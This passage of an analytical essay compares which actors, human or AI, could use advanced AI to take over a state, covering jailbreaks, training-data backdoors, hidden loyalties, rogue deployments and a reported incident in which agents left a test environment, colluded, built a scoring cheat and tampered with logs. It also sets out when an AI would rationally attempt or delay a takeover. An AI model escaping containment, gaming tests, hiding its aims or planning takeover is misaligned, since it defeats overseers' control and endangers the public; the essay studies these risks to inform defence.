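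Days later, Anthropic shut off access to Fable 5 and its more restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, after the Trump administration imposed export controls on them. Masnick and Gellis report that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, prompted the controls, and that Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had alerted the government. A government can therefore override a company's control over access. But this intervention left fewer people with access, and export controls do little to restrict a company's own leaders. By November, Anthropic was offering a later version to the public.

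The unreleased models that Mills reported on suggest a larger gap, which so far appears to be between the companies and everyone else. Many employees use internal models, and there is no public evidence that any executive has sole use of one. This could change if AI replaces the researchers who now need access.

### The foreign state

A foreign state has an army, intelligence services and a large budget, and may have advanced AI, but it has no authority over anyone in the country it wants to control.

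Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely actors to tamper with other people's AI systems, because they have the money, the skill and a record of similar operations. But tampering is much easier than takeover. A compromised drone might ignore targets with a certain marking, which could help win a battle but would not make judges, police officers and tax officials obey a foreign government.

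A foreign state would need an occupying force or a local partner to rule another country. If AI could supply the occupying force, the local population's refusal to cooperate would matter less. Until then, helping a friendly general or president would usually take less capable AI than ruling directly. The risk of retaliation also discourages open attempts to take over.

US companies could refuse to sell advanced AI to governments that seem likely to misuse it. Davidson worried on AXRP that this would only delay the problem, because China would eventually develop its own powerful AI and sell access to autocracies.

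### The outsider

A lone outsider has a public account and perhaps some savings. AI would have to supply the plan, the money and the force, and then persuade or replace everyone who would otherwise refuse to cooperate. The outsider also has no capability lead over the police or the army.

AI refusals matter most for an outsider, who cannot retrain a company's model. Users can remove the safeguards from downloadable models, but these models are weaker.

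Outsiders can still interfere with AI systems. Banerjee and Aarne describe a security researcher, known as Pliny the Liberator, who placed text in public code repositories that DeepSeek used to train its R1 model. The text let users bypass the model's safeguards. They also cite Anthropic researchers' finding that 250 malicious documents were enough to put a backdoor in models of very different sizes. But people who plant text online can't control whether a company trains on it or exactly what the model learns. Banerjee and Aarne think terrorist groups are moderately likely to attempt such attacks, but less likely than states to succeed.

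An outsider's most plausible path to seizing power may be to first win an election or build a large company, perhaps with AI's help. The resources gained would lower the AI capability needed to seize power. However, this takes years and exposes the person to the usual checks on politicians and businesses.

### What people would still have to do

Controlling important AI systems is different from controlling a state. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (Sahoo and Shenk, 2026) studies a small hand-worked model in which a government orders a high-risk AI workload to stop. Five AI agents manage planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity checks and continuity of service. No single agent can defeat the order, but 10 of the 31 possible groups can, even though each agent does only what its rules permit.

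For example, the scheduling agent can classify the workload as critical and create a spare copy that the stop order does not cover. The continuity agent then starts the copy, while the government's records still show that the stop is in force.

The result suggests that a head of government could lose practical control of AI that he legally commands, while the company that runs the systems might still control them. No agent in the model is plotting anything, and Sahoo and Shenk ran no experiment, so the result doesn't show that real systems fail in this way.

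Sahoo and Shenk argue that turning such a failure into a coup would require people to act. Officials, commanders and AI providers would have to decide whether to comply, and the plotters would need enough force and legitimacy to displace the executive and establish their own authority. In Myanmar in 2021, for example, control of communications helped the military consolidate its rule, but human commanders carried out the seizure.

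How long these requirements last depends on how many people AI can replace. As long as AI mostly gives advice and manages computers, a plotter still needs officials and soldiers, and the head of government starts with the most of them. If AI replaces the police, the army and the civil service, there will be far fewer people who could refuse to cooperate. Legitimacy would still be useful, because a ruler whom people accept needs less force.

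### Which actor needs the least AI

| Actor | Already has | Lacks | What AI would have to supply | What would still be missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government | Lawful orders, appointments, formal command of the army | Obedience to illegal orders | Competent, openly loyal workers and weapons | Approval to install them |
| General | Troops, weapons, officers' trust | Support from other units, a working government | Control of what officers believe, then administration | Legitimacy, and the cooperation of officials |
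| Company head | The best models, computing power, money | Force and public authority | Undetectable loyalties, or a private force built quickly | Deployment in the army or time to build, and legitimacy |
| Foreign state | Its own army, spies, money, perhaps frontier AI | Authority inside the target country | Hacking on a large scale, then a force to occupy the country | Local cooperation and legitimacy |
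| Outsider | A public account | Nearly everything | Money, followers, force and administration | A capability lead, access and legitimacy |

In an established democracy, actors lower in the table probably need more capable AI to take over the state. This ranking is a judgement.

The head of government needs the least capable AI because he can openly ask for AI that is loyal to him, from people who are used to following his orders. The general already has some force, but the soldiers and officials he still needs have no duty to help him, and in established democracies they expect one another to refuse. In countries where coups are common, the general might need less capable AI than the head of government, or none at all, as senior officers have often seized power without it.

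The company head needs more capable AI than the president or the general, because the AI would have to provide force or hide its loyalty from experts. Placing the foreign state below the company head is the least certain part of the ranking. A powerful state has far more force of its own, but the company's models may already be in use inside the target government. The outsider comes last because AI would have to do everything it does for the others and also replace the resources they start with.

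The actor with the lowest threshold will not necessarily reach it first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a president needs AI of level 60 and a company head needs level 75. If the government uses models of level 55 while the company has an unreleased model of level 76, only the company head has a capable enough model. The president may also have to wait years for the army to install the systems he needs.

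Davidson saw arguments on both sides about whether a president or a company head was more likely to succeed. On AXRP, he put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up". To support it, he imagined two uncertain steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because either a president or a company head could stage the coup.

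## What an AI system acting for itself starts with

An AI system acting for itself can start with a great deal, because the people who run it give it computers, passwords, budgets and work that others rely on. It could use any of these to help it take over, even though it holds no office, commands no troops and legally owns nothing.

Computing power determines how many copies of a system can run at once and how fast each one works. If the work divides neatly, 1,000 copies, each working ten times as fast as a person, could do the work of 10,000 people. Permissions determine what those copies can reach, such as a company's code, its bank account or a fleet of drones. With money, the system can rent more computers and pay people. Human helpers may know what they are helping with, or may be employees who think they are following normal instructions. Trust makes the other resources more useful.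 For example, permission to write code gives a system much more freedom once engineers have stopped reading what it writes.

Running more copies of a model, or running it faster, could count as either more capability or more resources. A company that buys ten times as many chips can run ten times as many copies of a model without improving it. The simplest approach is to count the model as the capability and the chips as a resource.

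Other people can take away most of these resources. A company can cancel a password or switch off a server, much as a president can dismiss a general. A dismissed general's soldiers may still follow him out of loyalty, but an AI system can't rely on loyalty to keep its access to a server. Its real starting resources are therefore the ones it could keep using after people noticed, or could use before anyone could stop it.

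### Inside a company, across an economy, or outside anyone's control

An AI system inside its developer's network starts near more computing power than it would find almost anywhere else. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access to their most capable internal models to study this position. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. The companies could redact information or leave the study without anyone knowing, so the published evidence may be incomplete.

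A system in this position might also shape its successors. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety organisation Redwood Research, describes AI systems that run the development of the next model and give it values that suit their purposes. But the developer employs some of the people best able to notice this, and it can shut down the whole network.

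A system that businesses and armies use everywhere has less computing power in any one place, but it has permissions in thousands of places and no single off switch. Greenblatt imagines AI systems that already operate companies and robot soldiers, where one starts a takeover and the others join because the moment seems right. Officers in a coup also have to decide whether to join. Copies of one model might predict each other better than officers can, though systems from rival companies might not. Greenblatt adds that an AI system trained to report conspiracies may not help if people cannot understand the conspiracy it reports, or if the report comes after the robots have started to act.

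An AI system outside anyone's control has permissions that nobody can cancel, but it has to find and pay for its own computers. Holden Karnofsky, who has written about how AI could defeat humanity, suggests that it could earn money online and recruit people through deception, threats or sincere promises. Those people could rent servers and buy property in their own names, which would make the operation hard for authorities to spot.

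| Position | What the system already has | What it still needs | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside its developer | Data centres, company code, perhaps a role in training its successor | Secrecy, then force | The company |
| Across an economy or army | Payments, machines, people's trust, perhaps weapons | Cooperation between many separate systems | Many owners, each with control of a small part |
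| Outside anyone's control | A copy of itself and whatever it took with it | Computers, money, helpers and force | Anyone who can find it |

### How deployment lowers the threshold

The earlier bottleneck example shows how a system's position could change its threshold. In that example, a takeover needs 10 units each of money, access and skill, and AI of level a supplies a units of skill, a/2 of money and a/4 of access. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a company first tests a model in isolation, then uses it internally, then sells it to banks, factories and government departments.

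| Where the model runs | Money it controls | Access it has | AI level needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolated test | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Inside the company | 0 | 5 | 20 |
| Across the economy | 6 | 8 | 10 |

In the isolated test, access is the bottleneck, and the AI needs level 40 to supply all 10 units of it. Inside the company, the AI lacks 5 units of access and 10 units of money, and needs level 20 to supply each. Once the model is in use across the economy, its customers have supplied most of both, and skill becomes the bottleneck. The same level 15 model would fall well short in the first two positions and have more than enough capability in the third.

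The example exaggerates the effect in some ways. It adds up the access of every copy, but a copy that runs a payroll and one that steers a drone have combined access only if they cooperate. Customers can also revoke access after a scare. A company that sells a model widely gives it to the defenders too, which matters when a takeover depends on a lead over them. Still, businesses and armies have their own reasons to give AI systems more permissions each year, so an AI system's starting resources could grow without any effort by the system.

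### The Hugging Face incident

AI agents can also gain access that nobody meant to give them. In July 2026, the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face started in a test environment with no direct internet connection. OpenAI (2026) reported that the models reached the internet and Hugging Face's systems. It also reported that they entered four accounts on outside services, using login details that other people had left exposed, and stored data in one of those accounts. According to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend.

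They also gained one another's help. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises what METR and Redwood Research found. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be working separately collaborated, and within four hours they had developed a cheat that worked across the whole test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept it, and some tried to tamper with logs. CSIS cites a timeline in which agents had coordinated similarly weeks earlier. OpenAI fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days agents had rebuilt their means of communication.

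The agents obtained internet access, storage and collaborators, all of which would be useful in a takeover. They did not obtain money, weapons or human helpers, and they could not keep what they had. Hugging Face detected and stopped the activity on its systems, and OpenAI deactivated an internal prototype, the more capable of the models involved.

The incident also does not show how often a released model would behave like this, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the models' tendency to refuse and switched off other safeguards to measure the most they could do. The models' apparent fixation on the test is some reassurance about their aims, but it means that pursuing a test score was enough to make agents seek access they lacked, without any wish for power.

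### What "takeover-capable AI" means

Some researchers call AI "takeover-capable" once these dangers become acute. They disagree about how to define the term, mainly because any definition depends on assumptions about everyone else.

Greenblatt first defined it as AI that would have more than a 25% chance of taking over the world if no other actor had powerful AI. Indirect routes counted, such as escaping and building a stronger successor, helping its developers seize power, or joining forces with an adversary of the United States.

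Lukas Finnveden, who co-wrote Forethought's paper on coups, objected that the definition depends too much on its assumption about other actors. If nobody else could ever have powerful AI, a leading AI company or a large country would have a huge advantage over the rest of the world as soon as it developed something better. Its chance of taking over might then exceed 25% if it wanted to, so existing AI might already qualify. Finnveden suggested fixing the definition by requiring the original AI systems to hold power at the end, even if people had helped them. This would clearly exclude the systems of the time, but it would also exclude takeover by humans.

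Greenblatt then proposed a different test, under which AI is takeover-capable once plausible interventions on known human institutions, made within a few months, would no longer be enough to prevent a plausible takeover. Either the AI might be able to take over by itself whatever those institutions did, or a group of people might be able to use it to take over quickly enough to resist any intervention. A rogue deployment inside OpenAI would not qualify if outsiders could defeat it by forcing the company to improve its security.

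Finnveden asked what intervention would stop China from having a 25% chance of taking over if no other country could build powerful AI. China could develop its own supply chains and put its factories and data centres underground. Greenblatt replied that delaying a takeover would count as preventing it. Counting delays makes the definition easier to apply, but its users still have to decide how long a delay must be.

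Finnveden's alternative replaces the single threshold with questions about two events. The first event is the theft of current models. To assess it, Finnveden compares two scenarios. In one, AI developers immediately become good enough at security to protect all their future models. In the other, thieves steal the current models just before that happens. The theft would be catastrophic if it made an AI-assisted takeover much more likely, perhaps twice as likely. Both scenarios assume that future models are safe from thieves. Otherwise, the theft of current models would seem harmless merely because thieves would soon steal better ones.

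The second event is the unsafe deployment of a power-seeking system. The comparison is between developers who immediately become good at judging when a model is too dangerous to deploy and developers who become equally good six months later. If the delay at least doubles the risk, unsafe deployment is already catastrophic. Greenblatt had considered similar ideas and found them even harder to reason about.

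Three cases show how the definitions differ. The first is the best model a leading company has today. The second is a moderately stronger model that controls most of the weapons of the world's strongest army. The third is a far stronger model that its developer keeps in a secure data centre while rival companies have equally good ones. The entries for these cases are judgements.

| Test | Today's best model | Model running the strongest army | Far stronger model in a data centre |
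|---|---|---|---|
| 25% chance if nobody else has powerful AI | Possibly, through stronger successors | Probably | Probably, because the test removes its rivals |
| Interventions within months no longer enough | Probably not | Yes, if nobody could disarm it in that time | Only if it could defeat any security that people added |
| Theft doubles the risk | Probably not, because better models would soon overtake the stolen one | Probably not, because the thief would not get the army | Possibly, if the thief had no equal model but had large data centres |
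| Six months' delay in good judgement doubles the risk | Possibly, because developers could deploy much stronger models in that time | Probably | Probably |

In the second case, a thief who copied the model would gain little, but the model itself might be able to take over because it controls weapons. Theft and unsafe deployment are different dangers because a thief and a deployed system start with different resources.

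Finnveden's suggested factor of two has the same weakness as the uplift ratio. It would count a rise in risk from 2% to 5% as catastrophic, but not a rise from 20% to 23%.

Greenblatt's revised definition is probably the most useful for a government, because it identifies when it would be too late to act. But whether an AI meets the definition depends as much on the institutions as on the AI, so a government that needs two years to inspect a data centre would face takeover-capable AI sooner than one that could do it in a week.

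### Strength in numbers

Karnofsky argues that AI with roughly human ability could take over the world if there were enough copies of it. A more common view is that AI would need abilities far beyond any human's.

Training a model takes far more computing power than running it. Karnofsky imagined a company training the first AI system able to do any job that a person could do remotely. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimated that the computers used for training could then run several hundred million copies of the system for about a year each. That is more than 100 times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money to rent more computers and research how to run more copies on the same chips.

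People could try to switch off AI systems that were acting for themselves. Karnofsky expects this to make a takeover harder, but thinks a large population of AI systems could probably find somewhere safe from shutdown, and would need only a modest amount of property to do so. He also doubts that competition between AI companies would protect anyone if the companies' systems cooperated against humans.

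The argument depends heavily on that cooperation. Karnofsky assumes it to separate whether AI systems could win from whether they would try. In practice, several hundred million copies would mostly be doing separate jobs for separate customers, and they would have to find one another and agree on a plan without anyone noticing. The 1,200 agents in the OpenAI incident managed something similar on a much smaller scale, but they were all taking the same test.

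### When an attempt would make sense

An AI system that could take over might still do better by not trying. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out what must be true for an attempt to be rational. The system must make plans and carry them out, and must include takeover among the options it considers. It must also care about some outcome in the world over a period long enough for power to be useful. A system that only wants to deliver coffee within five minutes would not benefit from a takeover that takes a year.

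Its incentives must also favor the attempt. Suppose it values a successful takeover at S, a failed one at F, and the best result it could get without trying at B. Trying is worthwhile only if its chance of success, p, satisfies:

p > (B − F) / (S − F)

If S is 100, F is 0 and B is 60, the system needs a chance of succeeding above 60%. That minimum would rise to 90% if people offered it a peaceful arrangement worth 90, and fall to 10% if it expected only 10 from them. The coup plotter faces the same condition, with the plotter's current job in place of the peaceful alternative. Inhibitions, such as a strong aversion to lying or harming people, also raise the minimum. An aversion that reduced the value of an attempt by 15 would raise it from 60% to 75%.

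Carlsmith points out that the classic arguments about AI takeover assume a system so capable that it would almost certainly succeed, by many different routes. The risk of failure would then hardly deter it, and if it were inhibited from taking one route, it could take another. For a weaker system with only a few routes, even a roughly instilled inhibition might be enough to prevent an attempt. A system that requires a higher chance of success before it tries to seize power needs more capability, so developers could raise the capability threshold by shaping a system's motivations as well as by limiting what it controls.

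Critics also doubt that a system with unusual goals would naturally choose to seize power. Most people do not fully share their neighbours' values, yet they trade, bargain and obey the law instead of trying to take over. This comparison is most convincing while AI systems are about as strong as the people around them, and less so for a system that could win at little risk, because hardly anyone has ever been in that position.

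An AI system that waits to act may become more capable and gain more resources as companies deploy it more widely. But further training may change its goals, or its developer may retire it, as OpenAI did with the prototype. The table uses invented numbers and assumes that the system gets nothing if either happens before it acts.

| | Act now | Wait 1 year | Wait 2 years | Wait 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
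| Chance that an attempt would succeed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 60% |
| Overall chance if it loses its opportunity in 20% of years | 10% | 24% | 32% | 31% |
| Overall chance at 50% a year | 10% | 15% | 12.5% | 7.5% |
| Overall chance at 70% a year | 10% | 9% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The system does best to wait two years if the yearly risk is 20%, but to act at once if it is 70%, even though nine in ten immediate attempts would fail. The first serious attempt could therefore come from a system much weaker than the usual scenarios suggest. A system that expected its successor to have similar goals would have less reason to hurry. Early systems may also act too early or too late, because their training need not have made them good at this choice.

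Failed attempts would give people a warning. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed Greenblatt, expected AI systems to cause smaller disasters before any takeover, such as perhaps killing a thousand people to raise a company's profits. He thought society would then respond. Greenblatt worries that developers would train their models against the misconduct they caught and unintentionally reward the misconduct they missed. Karnofsky compares the situation to a rebellion, in which people mostly avoid hopeless attacks and rise up together when they see a chance.

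### The conquistadors

Very small groups have taken over large states a few times in history. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, Kokotajlo (2020) uses three of these cases to argue that a would-be conqueror can start with a tiny share of the world's power and only a modest advantage in technology and strategy.

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men and set out to conquer an Aztec empire of several million people. Francisco Pizarro attacked the larger Inca empire with 168 soldiers. Afonso de Albuquerque usually had about a thousand European soldiers, and by 1513 he had captured strategic ports around the Indian Ocean, sometimes from opponents with more cannons. Cortés and Pizarro each took the emperor hostage and ruled through him for a time. Matthews similarly found that coups succeed more often when the plotters capture the leader.

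Allies made the biggest difference to the numbers. Kokotajlo puts the Aztec force in the final battle of 1521 at 80,000 to 300,000 warriors, at least 160 times as many men as Cortés had landed with. By then Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 local warriors, many of whom resented Aztec rule. The two sides were roughly equal in size, and Spaniards made up about 1% of his force. In the contest formula, these allies count as resources, so the multiplier he needed fell from at least 160 to between 0.4 and 4.

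Kokotajlo attributes the conquests to both better technology and more experience of this kind of war and diplomacy. He doubts that 500 local warriors with the same equipment and training would have conquered Mexico. By analogy, he thinks an AI system might not need any new weapons, only better software and about the same advantage in cunning that Cortés had.

Critics of the comparison think Kokotajlo understates the role of smallpox and other Old World diseases, which killed much of the population of the Americas. Kokotajlo replied that even a 90% loss of strength would have left the defenders far stronger on paper. On the figures above, odds of 160 to one would still have been 16 to one. The critics answered that a state that has lost 90% of its people hardly has a chain of command, so its strength falls by much more than 90%. Kokotajlo at first limited his conclusion to times of chaos,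 but withdrew that limit after reading three histories of the conquests. Disease played no part in Afonso's success, but he captured ports and did not try to rule empires.

Others think the technological gap was larger than Kokotajlo allows. The peoples of the Americas had never fought cavalry, and Portuguese ships were a major advantage in a war over ports. The conquistadors also claimed to represent a powerful king, which may have helped Cortés and Pizarro get their first audiences. An AI system without a human backer would have no such claim.

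Cortés's local allies did not know what Spanish rule would be like, and the Spanish later broke their treaties with them. People today have had many warnings about AI takeover, and they built the AI systems themselves. But an AI system trained on human writing would have far more information about its opponents than Cortés had about Mexico.

The conquests also took longer than the early victories suggest. Pizarro captured the Inca emperor soon after arriving in 1532, but a later ruler, Manco Inca, escaped and destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements. Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

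## Whether human takeover would come before AI takeover

Cortés and Pizarro started with very little and still won whole states, but an actor who starts with a great deal should find it easier. A president or the head of an AI company could use the same AI system that might one day take over by itself, and could add an army or a company to it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore expect human takeover to become a danger before AI takeover does. The argument has four premises:

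1. An actor who starts with more resources needs less capable AI.
2. Some people start with more than any AI system does.
3. These people can use a new AI system as soon as it exists.
4. Some of them would try to take over.

If the first three premises are true, human takeover becomes possible first. The fourth matters only for whether it is likely to happen.

Human takeover could become possible before AI takeover and still be less likely to happen first. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human takeover has a 2% chance of happening each year once it is possible, and that AI takeover becomes possible two years later and has a 5% chance each year from then on. Twelve years after human takeover becomes possible, there would be an 18% chance that a person had taken over first and a 35% chance that an AI system had.

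The takeover more likely to happen first may not be the more likely one overall, because one can follow the other. Suppose human takeover has a 40% chance of happening first and AI takeover has a 30% chance. If a human ruler then had a 50% chance of losing power to their own AI systems, the overall chance of AI takeover would be 50%.

In many states, human takeover has already come first. Generals and presidents have seized power there, and they needed no AI capability to do it. The argument matters more for established democracies, where such takeovers are rare, and for the world as a whole, which nobody has ever taken over.

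### Whether a person needs less capable AI

More resources most reliably lower the AI capability needed to seize power when one actor has everything another has and more. This is nearly true of the head of an AI company compared with a model that runs inside it. He can give the model orders, so he can use everything it controls as well as his own money, staff and contacts. If the model could seize power for itself from inside the company, it could presumably do so on his behalf.

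A person can use AI to seize power only if the model obeys them, whereas an AI takeover requires a model that pursues its own aims. If a company built a very capable model that obeyed nobody, an AI takeover might be possible and a human takeover might not. Which would come first therefore depends on how reliably models do what people intend, as well as on who has more resources.

Either kind of takeover might require AI that can hide its real aims. Davidson told AXRP that he strongly expects people to be able to build secret loyalties before AI systems can scheme successfully on their own. A company head could set a million capable AI systems to study the available tests and train a model to pass them. A model scheming alone would have to work out its situation, pass tests it had never seen and choose when to act. The company head could also keep some better tests secret, leave them out of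 the model's training, and use them to check that it was loyal to him.

The Hugging Face incident is some evidence against this view, because nobody had trained the agents to cheat together. But Hugging Face noticed the break-in, and hiding from a developer for months would be much harder.

### When AI is already everywhere

Today, a president or a company head clearly starts with more resources than any AI system. This could change as businesses and armies hand more work to AI. Suppose a president controls 15% of a country's resources and nobody else controls more. Copies of one model run machines, payments and weapons that make up another 40%, on behalf of a thousand owners with 0.04% each. None of those owners could take over, but if the copies acted together, they would start with more than twice as much as the president.

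AI copies might find it easier to conspire than their owners would. A large human conspiracy can need thousands of people, and any of them could report it. AI systems doing the same work might all come from a handful of models with similar training, so if one copy were willing to join, most of the others probably would be too. Models from rival companies could also strike a bargain, because only a few parties would have to agree. But people could offer a reward for exposing the conspiracy, and one group of AI systems might do better by accepting it and reporting the others, as long as people could tell whether the accusation was true.

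Automating an army lowers the AI capability needed for both human takeover and AI takeover. A president no longer needs soldiers to carry out an illegal order, and the software that runs the weapons needs less capability to seize power for itself.

Until AI is that widespread, people have an advantage that AI systems would struggle to replace, which is the cooperation of other people. Otto Barten, who comments on existential risk, describes a common argument against AI takeover, that an intelligence needs society's help to become powerful and society will help only an intelligence that shares its aims. He considers the argument less relevant to a takeover by an AI company or a government, because some people would already be cooperating with it.

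### Access and refusals

The head of the company that trains a new AI system can use it before release, but most other people have to wait. The system itself has its abilities as soon as training ends. Its developers may need months of testing to find out what those abilities are, so the system could act on a new one before any human plotter knew about it.

*How should we update on AI enabled coups post Mythos* (2026) argues that control over who can use a model is a nearer danger than a model seizing power by itself. With a model like Mythos, a smaller group could disrupt important computer systems at a decisive moment. A commenter added that AI could enable coups well before it reached superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. That is probably true of an ordinary coup in which AI helps with planning or hacking. But the main route the post connects to Mythos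 is hacking an army's autonomous weapons, which requires the army to have deployed many of them first.

Models that refuse to help could reverse the order. If every version of a model refused to assist with a coup, including those used by the company's own staff, even a very capable model would be of little use to a plotter. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, one commenter suggested that companies should never produce a helpful-only model at any stage of training. Someone replied that companies could make one when a particular test required it and delete it afterwards.

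However, a model that resists its owner's orders has to act on values of its own. If developers got those values wrong, the model might be harder to correct, which could make AI takeover more likely. The danger is greater if the model takes action to stop the plotter than if it only declines to help.

### Whether leaders would try

A leader who could take over may not want to. Barten points out that J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, did not take over. But Oppenheimer never commanded the bombs. The head of an AI company may control both the model and the computers it runs on, so his restraint would matter more.

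Davidson finds it easy to believe that someone would try to seize power. He told AXRP that many people want more power, and that AI development will by default give a great deal of it to very few people. The historical evidence for this is stronger for sitting leaders, who have tried dozens of times to stay in office unconstitutionally, than for company heads.

The number of people with the opportunity also matters. If ten people could take over, and each had an independent 2% chance of trying in a given year, there would be an 18% chance that at least one of them tried. A thousand copies of one AI model would have similar aims because of their shared training, so their chances of trying would not be independent. If one copy would never try, the others probably wouldn't either.

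### How long the gap would last

AI takeover might become possible so soon after human takeover does that the order makes little difference. With the 2% yearly chance from the earlier example, the chance of a human takeover during the gap would be 4% if the gap lasted two years, 1% if it lasted six months, and less than 0.2% if it lasted one month.

The length of the gap depends on how fast AI improves. Two thresholds that are two years apart at the past rate of progress would be one year apart at twice that rate and about ten weeks apart at ten times that rate. A 2026 forecast on Finnveden's LessWrong page cites METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times as fast. The forecasters expected that, without a deliberate slowdown, a company would probably have AI good enough to replace all its human researchers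 in 2027. They gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. If such systems sped up research further, thresholds that now look far apart could be reached within months of each other.

A short gap would be a bigger obstacle for some plotters than for others. An officer who needs AI only to mislead other commanders could act within days. A president who needs the army to buy and install loyal robots may need years, but he could start before the robots were good enough. He might insist now that all military AI obey him directly, then wait for the software to improve.

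Human takeover of a state will probably become possible before AI takeover of that state, unless AI systems already run much of it. The case for human takeover coming first is weaker for the whole world, because even the most powerful president starts with a small share of the world's resources, and AI would have to supply most of the rest. Becoming possible first would not mean that human takeover is more likely overall. Davidson told AXRP in August 2025 that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important danger from advanced AI, behind AI takeover. But he thought additional work on coups would be more valuable because so few people were doing it.

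### Whether one takeover could prevent the other

If human takeover came first, it might prevent AI takeover. A commenter raised this possibility in 2025, in reply to Davidson's claim that work on AI-enabled coups would be worthwhile even if human takeover were only a tenth as bad as AI takeover. The commenter argued that the same reasoning could count against that work, because a human takeover might be very good news if it ended the race to build more powerful AI and that race caused most of the risk of AI takeover.

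To see when this would be true, suppose that AI takeover loses all of the future's value, human takeover loses 10%, and no takeover loses nothing. Now suppose that the chance of human takeover rises by a small amount, e. A share f of this increase comes from cases that would otherwise have ended in AI takeover, and the rest comes from cases that would have had no takeover. The expected loss changes by:

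e × (0.1 × (1 − f) − 0.9 × f) = e × (0.1 − f)

A higher chance of human takeover therefore reduces the expected loss only if f is above 10%. For example, if that chance rises by ten percentage points, the expected loss falls by 2% of the future's value when f is 30%, but rises by 0.5% when f is 5%.

If human takeover were equally likely to replace any other outcome, f would be the chance of AI takeover when no person takes over. Anyone who put that chance above 10% would then have to conclude that a slightly higher chance of human takeover would be good.

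Finnveden called this a good point, but he doubted that human takeover would replace all other outcomes equally. Most people would oppose a coup, so its leader could not easily use people to keep the AI systems under control. The leader would have to trust the systems to seize power and then hand it over. Disloyal systems would probably keep it, so if the leader did receive power, the systems were probably loyal and AI takeover had probably been unlikely anyway. Successful human takeovers would therefore mostly replace futures in which nobody took over.

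The effect can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI systems are disloyal in 30% of cases and would eventually take over in all of them. If coup leaders succeeded equally often with loyal and disloyal AI, f would be 30%, well above the 10% needed. But suppose that loyal systems always hand over power and disloyal ones do so only one time in ten. Then:

f = (0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7) = 4%

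A higher chance of human takeover would now make the future worse on average, even though AI takeover is ten times as bad and has a 30% chance of happening without a coup.

Finnveden also expected that little risk of AI takeover would remain after a successful coup. A critic replied that other countries would still be racing, and that AI systems that had found a human leader useful for taking over the United States might keep using him while they gained more power. The critic added that a country that had failed to prevent a coup had probably also neglected basic AI safety work. Finnveden answered that a country with a big lead could soon end the international race too, but he accepted that this would not work if the race were close.

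Human takeover is less attractive if AI systems could still take power from the human ruler later. If the chance of that is r, the expected loss from a human takeover is 0.1 + 0.9r of the future's value. With r at 30%, the loss is 37%, so f would have to be above 37% instead of 10%.

### How coup attempts could help AI take over

Davidson replied that reducing the risk of human takeover would usually also reduce the risk of AI takeover. If the winner of the AI race could rule personally and everyone else had to submit, companies and governments would have more reason to race. Disloyal AI systems could also divide and rule by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence in the process, as Davidson believed the conquistadors had done.

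People who attempted a coup would also weaken the safeguards against AI takeover. They might train AI to hide its loyalties and pass every audit, push one company's models into the armed forces, or deploy AI widely without proper checks. They might follow plans from AI advisers that they did not fully understand and could not show to anyone else. This argument applies best to a company head, who would need to deceive others. A president who openly demanded obedience would have less reason to train AI to deceive, though he might still deploy it too quickly.

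The earlier calculation leaves these effects out. If every ten additional human takeovers came with one AI takeover that would not otherwise have happened, f would have to be above 20% for the human takeovers to help.

Davidson listed several measures that should reduce the risks of both human and AI takeover, including audits of what AI systems are really trying to do, security that prevents tampering with models, and clear rules for AI in government and the military. He thought that merging AI development into a single central project would probably reduce the risk from disloyal AI but make human takeover more likely. Finnveden also thought that the effects would vary between measures. He thought it would be great if fear of a coup led a government to require more audits, but the same fear might lead it to put its own allies in charge of AI companies, which would make a coup by those allies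 easier.

### A leader who only believes he rules

Humans might seem to be in charge after some takeovers when AI systems actually hold the power. On AXRP, Davidson described a president who wrongly believes his AI is loyal, gives it control of a robot army and stages a coup, which lays the groundwork for AI takeover. Finnveden raised a harder case, in which the AI systems are almost certain to end up in charge after the coup. They keep the leader in place for a while because he is convenient for international politics, and he believes he is ruling.

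If takeovers are classified by who holds power afterwards, Finnveden's case is an AI takeover from the beginning, although the leader, his supporters and foreign governments would all think a human had taken power. One test is whether the AI systems would obey an order that interfered with their plans, such as an order to shut down. But a leader who usually takes their advice might not give such an order for years, and until he did, he could not tell whether he was in charge.

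The choice of category affects how people describe the risks but not how large they are. If this case counts as AI takeover, genuine human takeovers leave little risk of AI takeover, but they mostly happen where there would otherwise have been no takeover. If it counts as human takeover, AI takeover is likely to follow. Finnveden pointed out that human takeover reduces the eventual risk of AI takeover by the same amount either way.

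This case also weakens the argument that human takeover would become possible first. An AI system that deceives a president gains the use of his orders, his army and his legitimacy. Suppose the president needs AI of level 60 to take over, and an AI system without a human backer needs level 90. If level 65 is enough to deceive the president and everyone who checks his AI, AI takeover becomes possible at level 65, soon after human takeover. The AI system might then be the first to succeed, even if the president made the first attempt.

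### Which takeover would be worse

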